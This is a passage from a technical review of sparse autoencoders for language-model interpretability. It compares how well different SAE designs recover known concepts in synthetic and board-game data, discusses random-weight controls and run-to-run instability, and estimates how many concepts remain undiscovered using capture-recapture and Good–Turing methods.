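When all concepts were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the concepts. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a cosine above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts. Korznikov and colleagues think this is because its strict limit on every activation leaves fewer alternative ways to rebuild the data.

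When the concepts varied in frequency, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So few concepts can explain so much of the variance partly because the most common 9% account for about 59% of all occurrences, and therefore for a similar share of the variance.

The results for equally common concepts show that an SAE can also rebuild activations from the wrong directions. There are so many ways to choose 20 directions out of 3,200 that most activations in a 100-dimensional space will be fairly close to some combination, even if none of the directions belongs to a true concept.

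### Why synthetic tests disagree

TopK's success depends on the data. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested six SAE designs on artificial activations with 768 dimensions and an average of 60 concepts present. They varied the number of concepts and how unequal the frequencies were, for 16 combinations in total. These are the average cosines for two of the designs when all concepts were equally common, with one latent per concept:

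| Number of concepts | TopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

Random directions would score a little over 0.1, so TopK recovered almost nothing in the largest setting, and the older ReLU design did better. Recovery also generally fell as frequencies became more unequal. Choi and colleagues suggest that this sensitivity may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether SAEs recover the truth.

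The number of active latents also affects how many concepts a method recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 concepts in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents and 23.4% with 50. Korznikov and colleagues could set the number of active latents correctly because they had generated the data, but nobody knows the right number for a language model.

An SAE can also have the right directions and still reconstruct poorly. With 3,072 equally common concepts, the ReLU SAE's directions were almost perfect, but it explained only 66% of the variance, about as much as the SAEs that recovered almost nothing in the test by Korznikov and colleagues. Choi and colleagues then kept the directions fixed and optimized each concept's strength separately for every activation instead of using the encoder's estimates. Explained variance rose to 89%, so about two thirds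 of the error had come from the encoder rather than from missing concepts.

Their own method, ConSDL, uses this kind of optimization throughout training, and it recovered nearly all the directions in all 16 settings. The concepts in these settings occur independently, so the result doesn't show how well the method would separate concepts that tend to occur together. On real vision and language models, ConSDL's dictionaries varied less between training runs than those of the six SAE designs. In the artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more between runs also tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.90), but for the real models there is no true dictionary to compare them with.

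### SynthSAEBench: correlated and nested concepts

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger and more realistic data set, with 16,384 concepts in 768 dimensions. The concepts differ in frequency, and an average of 34 are present at a time. Some tend to occur together. Two thirds of all the concepts belong to hierarchies, in which a concept like "dog" can occur only when "animal" does, and never at the same time as a sibling like "bird". "Dog" also tends to be stronger when "animal" is stronger.

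The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real dictionaries to be smaller than the number of concepts in the model. Besides explained variance, the benchmark measures:

- **Match to the true directions:** the average cosine when each latent is paired with a different concept.
- **Uniqueness:** the number of different concepts that are the closest match for some latent, divided by the number of latents.
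- **Detection:** how accurately each latent's activity indicates whether its closest concept is present, measured by precision, recall and $F_1$.

These scores are averages over latents, not over concepts. An SAE with perfect scores on all of them would still miss 12,288 of the 16,384 concepts, or 75%. So the benchmark tests whether the concepts an SAE finds are right more than whether it finds all of them.

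Matryoshka SAEs matched and detected the known concepts best, despite poor reconstruction. Their average $F_1$ peaked at about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained on the correct labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common concepts, so most of what the SAEs missed was available in the activations. BatchTopK and JumpReLU performed about equally well.

Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on match and detection. They choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what is still unexplained. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same concepts into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance by using accidental overlaps between directions, but their dictionaries matched the true concepts less well.

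The ranking of architectures is less certain. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got nearly the opposite result for Matryoshka SAEs. With 100 active latents, TopK had an average cosine of 0.83 with the true directions and Matryoshka had 0.38, the lowest of the four. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include plain TopK. They also used between 15 and 45 active latents, allowed each concept only one latent, and added a training term to stop Matryoshka latents from becoming permanently inactive. Any of these differences might matter, and neither paper explains the conflict. Korznikov and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE still explained 84% of the variance, so good reconstruction again occurred without good recovery.

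### Board games as a middle case

Models trained on board games have real learned activations, and many of the facts they need to represent are known. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used small language models trained on chess and Othello. The moves so far determine the board position, so researchers can work out whether, for example, there is a knight on f3, and check whether a latent responds to it.

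The study measured how well the best latent for each fact detected that fact, and how well the latents together reconstructed the board. The study's term for the first measure is "coverage", which has a different meaning from the coverage of a clustering method. SAEs generally did well on both measures, which also showed differences between SAEs that the usual metrics missed.

As a control, the study trained an SAE on a model with the same design but random weights, and this SAE did very poorly. The board information that the other SAEs found therefore came from what the models had learned. But the SAEs' scores cover only facts that follow from the rules of the game. A chess model might also represent threats or plans, and an SAE could miss all of them and still reconstruct the board perfectly.

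### Concepts that don't fit the architecture

The artificial data sets above represent every concept as a single direction, as SAEs assume. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each SAE design makes further assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and can miss concepts that don't fit them.

A ReLU latent is active when $w \cdot x + c > 0$, so it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU, which only moves the boundary. Suppose three concepts lie along the same direction, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the origin. A latent can isolate the farthest one with a boundary at 2.5. But a latent that is active at 2 must also be active at either 1 or 3, so no such latent can isolate the middle concept.

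With TopK and no offsets, tripling an activation's length triples the value of every latent and leaves their order unchanged, so all three concepts activate the same latents. TopK can only separate concepts that differ in direction. It also uses the same number of active latents for every activation, which is a problem when some concepts vary in more dimensions than others. In tests on artificial clusters, Hindupur and colleagues found large reconstruction errors for concepts with more dimensions than TopK had active latents.

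Hindupur and colleagues' alternative, SpaDE, activates latents according to the distance between the activation and a set of learned points, so a latent can respond to a limited region and the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE isolated concepts that the other designs couldn't, both in artificial clusters and in a small language model trained on formal languages. These tests somewhat favour SpaDE, because Hindupur and colleagues designed it for the two properties they were testing. They accept that there may be no single best design for all data.

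Curved concepts also complicate the scoring. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes two ways a dictionary can recover one. If a model represents the days of the week as a circle, the dictionary could have a few latents that together span the plane of the circle, or a separate latent for each of several points on it. Both could represent the days well, but a test that compares latents with one correct direction per concept has no suitable direction to use.

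### When recovery is possible in theory

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that data can determine the true directions under conditions similar to those in the theorem by Peng and colleagues. The sample needs at least as many activations as concepts. But training may still miss these directions, and Korznikov and colleagues point out that finding them is computationally hard in general. In their test with equally common concepts, TopK recovered nearly all of them, so the data must have contained enough information. The other three designs therefore failed because of the SAEs or their training.

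Sometimes the activation itself has lost the information. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three concepts in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the last two mostly cancel:

$$x = 0.5\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} + 1.0\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} + 0.8\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

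An SAE with exactly the right directions would output strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second concept, which is actually the strongest, would look weaker than the first, and the third would appear absent. No encoder could tell these strengths from the true ones from this activation alone, because both sets produce the same activation.

The problem goes away if interfering concepts never occur together. Cui and colleagues prove that an SAE can recover every concept when concepts are so rare that almost no activation contains more than one, and they conclude that SAEs generally fail otherwise. Their analysis assumes a simplified SAE that uses the same weights to encode and decode and has no sparsity penalty. Other SAEs can succeed under weaker conditions, as TopK's 99.9% recovery with 20 concepts present shows. Still, SAEs for language models often use dozens or hundreds of latents per token,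 so the theorem gives little assurance that they recover every concept.

### Partly random SAEs on real language models

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Since the true concepts are unknown, they compared ordinary SAEs with three versions that could learn only in part:

- **Frozen decoder:** the latents' directions stay random, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
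- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, while the activation thresholds and the latents' directions are learned.

If the usual metrics measure whether an SAE has found the model's concepts, ordinary SAEs should score much better on them than the random controls. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The editing test swaps latents to change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

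| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, best latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close. Descriptions of the latents gave correct predictions 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

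Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the partly random SAEs match the fully trained ones. No single partly random version came close on every metric. Across the models, layers and designs they compared statistically, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30.

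The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random. A latent whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true concept, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The latent could therefore carry a good deal of learned information and still fail a strict test for recovery. With the frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn to detect real concepts.

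Editing scores also need a baseline. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One frozen SAE for Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but it scored 0.49 on editing. The fully trained SAE scored 0.53, so the editing test hardly distinguishes the two on that model.

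The frozen encoder is the best control for probing, because random weights largely determine what each latent responds to. Its best latents scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained SAE and an expected 0.50 for guessing, so it achieved over 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. Among more than 73,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Researchers checking for known concepts can easily mistake such a latent for a discovery unless they run the same search on a random dictionary of the same size.

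### SAEs trained on random language models

Another control trains the SAE as usual but randomizes the language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used this control on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of the random models had random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, with or without the original token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the model's input). Others had the weights from before training began. The paper also tested the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the token occurred.

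TopK SAEs were trained on each model, and automatic descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE were scored on how well they identified the tokens that activated those latents. In the larger models, the scores were similar for the random and trained versions. The scores fell almost to the level of guessing when each token was given a new random embedding every time it appeared.

The difference between these controls suggests that even a random network tends to produce similar activations for a token each time it appears, as long as its embedding stays the same. A latent can then respond to that token, and a description such as "the word 'serendipitous'" will score well. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer. In trained models, latents responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would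 expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts.

A random model's activations carry information about the current input word, so a latent for a single word isn't necessarily a mistake. But thousands of such latents could have excellent interpretability scores and reflect nothing the model has learned. A high average score for a trained model therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found the model's more abstract concepts.

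Random weights made a much bigger difference in the board-game study, perhaps because it measured how well latents captured the position on the board. A single move doesn't determine that position, so a latent that responds to one token would do poorly. Heap and colleagues also point out that useful concepts in chess may not be rare the way words are, which would make them harder for an SAE to find by exploiting the structure of the input.

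### How far artificial data can stand in for a language model

The usual objection to the synthetic tests is that real activations may be structured differently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts may not be single directions, that the hierarchies and correlations in their data are simplified, and that real models may have properties nobody has thought to include. They also don't know how many concepts to generate or how much the directions should overlap.

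They argue that the benchmark is still useful as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails on data that fit its main assumption exactly is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This assumes that the artificial data are easier in other respects too, which may not be true. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical concept has a cosine of over 0.35 with its closest neighbour, compared with about 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Training might also lead a language model to use well-separated directions for concepts that often occur together, whereas random directions are well separated only by chance. The recovery rates of 7–9% are therefore not estimates of how many concepts SAEs find in language models.

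The synthetic tests are much stronger evidence against using reconstruction as proof of recovery. In artificial data, SAEs with an explained variance of about two thirds recovered anywhere from almost none of the concepts to nearly all of them, so a high explained variance does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true concepts. Inferring recovery from reconstruction in a language model requires a further reason to think that a wrong dictionary could not reconstruct the model's activations as well as the right one.

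## Estimating how many concepts are still missing

To estimate how many concepts a list is missing, researchers need some idea of the total. If a language model represents a fixed set of concepts, larger dictionaries and repeated runs should come closer to finding all of them, and their progress may indicate how many remain. But if each run divides up the activations differently, new entries will keep appearing, and counting them won't give a total.

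### Dictionaries that differ between runs

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the latents of two SAEs one-to-one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights, which determine when a latent is active, and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

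Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents, while two of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. In tests on Pythia, the overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active, and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs also agreed less than ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty. Earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had found more than 90% overlap for ReLU SAEs of this kind. The overlap therefore depends partly on the SAE and its training, so the 30% figure doesn't directly measure how well defined Llama's concepts are.

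Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, for a total of nine. On average, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero. Nine runs are too few to be sure where the curve ends up, but nothing in the results suggests that a few more runs would find all the missing concepts.

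Some latents that appear in only one run seem to represent real concepts. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in another run had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. In general, though, latents that recurred in more runs had better explanations.

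A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the unshared latents matter less to the model than one would expect from their number. It found that stable latents carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to uncommon surface patterns in the text. Many unstable latents also lie in subspaces that do recur between runs, so different runs may find the same information but describe it with different directions. In three dimensions, for example, two sets of perpendicular directions can span the same space even if no direction in one set has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, in which case a threshold of 0.7 would match none of them.

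Other causes of disagreement, such as massive activations, have little to do with which concepts the model has. Still, a count of the latents found in several runs will include some of the same information more than once.

### Latents that split and recombine

Changing the dictionary size also changes the list. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether SAEs approach a canonical list, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. It compares eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

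Leask and colleagues' first method, stitching, adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent is novel, because it contains information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the stitched SAE is probably representing the same information twice, and the new latent should replace a similar old one. Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity. For GPT-2, they classed a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

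By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the 768 in the smallest. One of these novel latents responds to the phrase "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the smallest SAE. The smallest SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs where this latent was active and 2.70 on other inputs. The second-smallest SAE's errors were 2.52 and 2.23.

Novel latents show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, but we would also expect them if dictionaries were approaching a fixed list. Some latents in larger dictionaries seem to combine several latents from smaller ones, which is a more serious problem for the idea of a fixed list. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. Or it can have nine latents, one for each combination,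 and use only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, the two dictionaries would have 200 and 10,000 latents, so the number of latents could grow fiftyfold without adding any information.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four to represent each original latent. It represented a latent for Albert Einstein with latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the meta-SAE latents used for an original latent, a language model picked the correct original from five options 73% of the time.

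However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. Some of the remaining variance may be specific to the original latent, such as what distinguishes Einstein from other famous scientists with a German background. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list, and recommend choosing a size to suit the task. They acknowledge that they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

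### The case for a fixed list

Peng and colleagues argue that a fixed list could exist despite these disagreements, because dictionaries that are too small, or use too few latents at a time, would produce them anyway. Their postulate is that a model's representation $f(x)$ of any input $x$ is exactly

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, a_i$$

where the $a_i$ are fixed, sufficiently distinct directions and at most $K$ of the strengths $z_i(x)$ are above zero. They call the $M$ entries atomic features.

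The uniqueness theorem rules out any exact dictionary that uses fewer than $K$ entries at a time. It also implies that an exact dictionary with even one entry fewer than $M$ would need at least $2K$ entries for some input. If $M$ is a million and $K$ is 100, a dictionary of 999,999 entries would need at least 200 for some input.

This theorem does not cover the coloured shapes, so the nine combinations can describe every shape with one entry instead of two without contradicting it. The theorem assumes that every set of $K$ features occurs together somewhere, at freely varying strengths. In the example, nothing is both red and blue, and "blue" and "square" always have the same strength in a blue square. The dispute therefore depends partly on how freely a real model's concepts combine, which neither paper measures.

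Real dictionaries are also smaller than $M$ and only approximate the activations, and the recovery principle covers such cases. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features except the $m$ most common. The principle states that a good enough dictionary with $m$ latents recovers every feature with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and rarer features qualify. Larger dictionaries should therefore find a growing prefix of the list of features in order of frequency.

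The guarantee is weak in practice. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the guarantee covers only the first $\sqrt{m}$ features, which is 100 for a dictionary of 10,000 and 1,000 for a dictionary of a million. If frequencies are proportional to $1/i$, as they roughly are for words, and $M$ is much larger than $m$, the guarantee may cover no features. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and in simulations their SAEs recovered a much larger share of the features than it guarantees. The principle also requires the dictionary to use the right number of active latents.

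Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. When they compared the latents' directions, 73% of the Gemini latents and 69% of the Nemotron latents in the dictionaries of 4,096 had a match in every larger size. The figures were 60% and 66% when they instead compared when the latents were active. Agreement was lower between dictionaries trained on different text, at 26% to 59%.

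They also predicted that broad latents lost through splitting would return in larger dictionaries. One example is the broad latent for text with the prefix "a". The table shows how often it was active on three longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | "ab" | "ap" | "as" | Separate latents for the longer prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% | No |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% | Yes |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% | Yes |

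At the middle size, the specific latents largely replace the broad latent. At the largest size, the dictionary has both. But dictionary size may not be the cause, because the number of active latents per text also varied, from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, the broad latent no longer disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents.

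The persistence result covers only about 2% of the largest dictionary, since 70% of 4,096 latents is roughly 2,900, and the latents that persisted tended to be the common ones. It doesn't show whether the other 98% would survive in a still larger dictionary. The result also comes from embedding models, which give one vector for a whole text, whereas most SAEs for language models work on the activation at each token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next. Templeton and colleagues found some support in Claude 3 Sonnet, where larger dictionaries had latents for rarer elements and cities, but they had chosen those concepts in advance.

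The evidence so far suggests that the most common concepts these methods find are fairly stable, but the rare ones are not. Because the missing concepts are mostly rare, it is difficult to estimate how many there are.

### How concept manifolds could stall the growth

Even if a fixed list exists, a larger dictionary may spend its extra latents on concepts it already has. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ latents among concepts. If concept $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and giving it $n_i$ latents leaves a loss of $L_i(n_i)$, the best allocation minimises

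$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

A concept that is simply present or absent needs only one latent, and adding a second doesn't reduce the loss. If all concepts are like this, $N$ latents represent the $N$ most common ones. For a concept manifold, such as a circle of times of day, each additional latent can reduce the loss a little by dividing the manifold into smaller pieces. If the manifold is common enough, this may reduce the total loss more than finding a rare new concept would.

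Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE in a case where only the most common concept is a manifold. The loss on that concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents represent it, and the $i$-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, a simulated SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts.

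The result follows from comparing how much one more latent reduces the loss in each place. On the manifold, it reduces the loss by about $\beta n^{-(1+\beta)}$, while finding the $D$-th concept reduces it by $D^{-1.5}$. These reductions are equal in the best allocation. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the manifold has about 97 million latents, then $D$ is about 3.3 million. A dictionary ten times as large would find only 5.4 times as many concepts.

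Michaud and colleagues don't settle whether this happens in real SAEs, which depends on how common different concepts are and what shape the manifolds have. But they found that when the points on an artificial manifold varied in their distance from the origin, additional latents soon stopped helping, and the SAE did not divide the manifold into ever smaller pieces. If real manifolds are similar, they may take up few extra latents.

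*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* examined five SAE designs at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using concepts such as colours, temperatures and years. For each concept, it added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how much of the manifold they could reconstruct. Reconstruction levelled off only after many more latents than the manifold has dimensions. Some of the latents for the concept of years responded to the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others carried information about the decade.

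So a single concept can take up many partly redundant entries in a dictionary. The study also suggests this could explain some of the disagreement between seeds, because a curve can be divided in many equally good ways. But it didn't test whether the SAEs missed rare concepts as a result, so it doesn't confirm that the growth stalls.

One response is to count groups of latents instead of single latents. The groups in the study were based on whether latents tended to be active together or to exclude one another, after allowing for how often each was active. This grouping recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. According to the study, the grouping is a workaround that can be unreliable when latents respond to several things.

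Peng and colleagues see manifolds as compatible with their theory. They show that a few features can produce a curved pattern if their strengths vary together, and that small sets of latents recover such patterns for dates and colours. On this view, a list of concepts doesn't need a separate entry for each curve, but researchers would still have to decide whether to count the curve or its parts.

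### More training data, more agreement

Some of the disagreement between dictionaries comes from training on too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with one trained on 500 million. They used essentially the same definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. These are the shares for Gemma-2-2B:

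| Training activations | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved much faster. Even when trained on 5 million activations, the SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. Two dictionaries can perform about equally well and have almost no latents in common by this strict test. The test may also be too strict for dictionaries that are still developing. In the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, 67% of latents had the same partner in both the encoder and decoder pairings, even though few of them were closely aligned.

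The agreement between independent runs may be lower than these figures suggest, because the two SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues compared may have started from the same random weights. In two of their three example pairs of latents, both latents have the same position in their dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

### A total from the overlap between two runs

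Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch are marked. The overlap between two lists of concepts can be used in the same way. Nobody appears to have published such an estimate for the concepts in a language model, so the calculation below uses a statistic that is untested for this purpose.

Suppose two runs each find 10,000 concepts, and 3,000 are on both lists. The second run has found 30% of the concepts on the first list. If it is equally likely to find any other concept, it has also found about 30% of all the concepts, so the total is about $10{,}000/0.3$, or 33,000. In general, for lists of length $n_1$ and $n_2$ with $s$ shared entries,

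$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{s}$$

The two lists contain 17,000 different concepts between them, so about 16,000 would still be missing.

This estimate relies on strong assumptions: the set of concepts is fixed, all concepts are equally easy to find, the runs are independent, every entry is a real concept, and the matching is correct. The table shows four invented cases. Each produces two lists of 10,000 entries with about 3,000 apparent matches, which gives an estimate of about 33,000 concepts.

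| What is wrong | True total | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Both runs always find the same 2,400 common concepts, and the rest of each list is a random sample of rare ones | 100,000 | Too low |
| Neither run can represent 20,000 of the concepts | 53,000 | Too low |
| The runs really share 6,000 concepts, but the matching recognises only half of them | 17,000 | Too high |
| 4,000 entries on each list don't correspond to any concept | 12,000 | Too high |

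SAEs probably violate all of these assumptions. They find common concepts more easily than rare ones, which lowers the estimate. Splitting can raise the estimate if one run has a single latent for a whole concept and another has several latents for its parts, because these latents may not match. The matching threshold can also move the estimate in either direction, since loosening it increases $s$ and lowers the total.

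The published overlaps show how unreliable the estimate can be. For two lists of the same length, the estimated total is that length divided by the share that matches. In the BatchTopK comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, the estimated total would be 45 times the length of the list after training on 5 million activations, and 3.5 times after training on 50 million. The model is the same in both cases, so most of this difference must come from the training.

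Paulo and Belrose's nine Pythia runs can be used to check an estimate based on two runs. An overlap of 42% between two dictionaries of 32,768 latents suggests a total of about 78,000 latents. But 35% of the latents in each of the nine dictionaries had no partner in any other, and these alone add up to about 103,000. The two-run estimate is therefore too low as a count of the latents that SAEs can produce. It could still be too high as a count of concepts, because some of the 103,000 may be fragments or alternative descriptions of the same information.

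Researchers could test the formula where they know the number of concepts. SynthSAEBench contains 16,384 artificial concepts, so they could train two SAEs on it with different seeds and compare the estimate with that number. In a real model, they could use a set of known size, such as the London boroughs.

### New concepts in the next document

Another approach is to examine documents one by one and count the concepts that appear only once. If later documents keep adding new concepts, many probably remain to be found. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, uses this count to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives the usual form, in which that probability is estimated by the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once.

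A document usually contains many concepts, so this problem needs a slightly different version, which *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) analyses. Suppose concept $i$ occurs in each document with probability $p_i$, independently of the other documents. It is absent from the first $n$ documents and present in the next one with probability $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. Adding this up over all concepts gives the expected number of new ones in the next document:

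$$\mathbb{E}[\text{new concepts}] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^n = \frac{\mathbb{E}[K_1]}{n+1}$$

Here $K_1$ is the number of concepts that occur in exactly one of $n+1$ documents. The second equality holds because a concept that occurs in only one document is equally likely to be in any of the $n+1$. With thousands of documents, the difference between $n$ and $n+1$ is negligible, so researchers can divide the number of single-document concepts by the number of documents they have.

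For example, if researchers examine 2,000 documents and 400 concepts each occur in just one of them, the next document should contain $400/2{,}000 = 0.2$ new concepts on average. The estimate needs no assumption about how common the different concepts are, which is a considerable advantage over the overlap formula.

But it gives the rate of discovery, not the number of missing concepts. These two situations would both be expected to produce 400 single-document concepts in a sample of 2,000:

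| Concepts not yet seen | How often each occurs | Expected in exactly two documents | New concepts in the next document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 documents | 80 | 0.2 |
| 200,000 | 1 in 1 million documents | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The number of concepts that occur in exactly two documents, $K_2$, helps distinguish the two situations. If all the rare concepts are about equally common, the number not yet seen is about $K_1^2/(2K_2)$. With $K_1 = 400$ concepts that occur in only one document and $K_2 = 80$ that occur in two, this gives 1,000. If some are much rarer than others, as is likely in a language model, the formula gives a lower bound on average. This bound is very unstable when $K_2$ is small, and in the second situation $K_2$ would usually be zero.

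*Forking* (2026) applies Good–Turing estimation to the text that language models process, to estimate how often a context will have a continuation that did not appear in the training data. Its estimates closely tracked the decline in new continuations as contexts became more common, but they were too low overall. As with the overlap formula, nobody appears to have used the method to count the concepts in a model's activations.

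Applying the calculation there would require a method that can detect a concept the first time it appears. Specht and colleagues' clustering pipeline can't do this, because each cluster needs at least 50 members. An SAE can record which latents are active in each document, but if its dictionary is fixed, the calculation only estimates how many of the SAE's latents have yet to activate. An SAE with 10,000 latents can't show more than 10,000 concepts, even if the model has a million.

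An agent such as HARP, which looks for concepts in one text at a time, would suit the calculation better, but its labels would need careful matching. If it called a concept "marine biology" in one document and "ocean life" in others, "marine biology" would be miscounted as a separate concept that occurs only once. If 100 of the 400 single-document concepts were such duplicates, the corrected rate would be 0.15 instead of 0.2. The documents must also be a random sample of the text that the estimate covers. A rate from Wikipedia articles doesn't predict how many new concepts will appear in computer code.

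The nine Pythia dictionaries allow a similar calculation with runs in place of documents. About 103,000 latents appeared in just one of the nine runs, so a tenth run should add about $103{,}000/9$, or 11,500, new latents. That is 35% of its dictionary, the same share that Paulo and Belrose found to be unique to one run. The calculation is useful for predicting how many new latents another run would produce, but it is little help in estimating how many of them would be new concepts.

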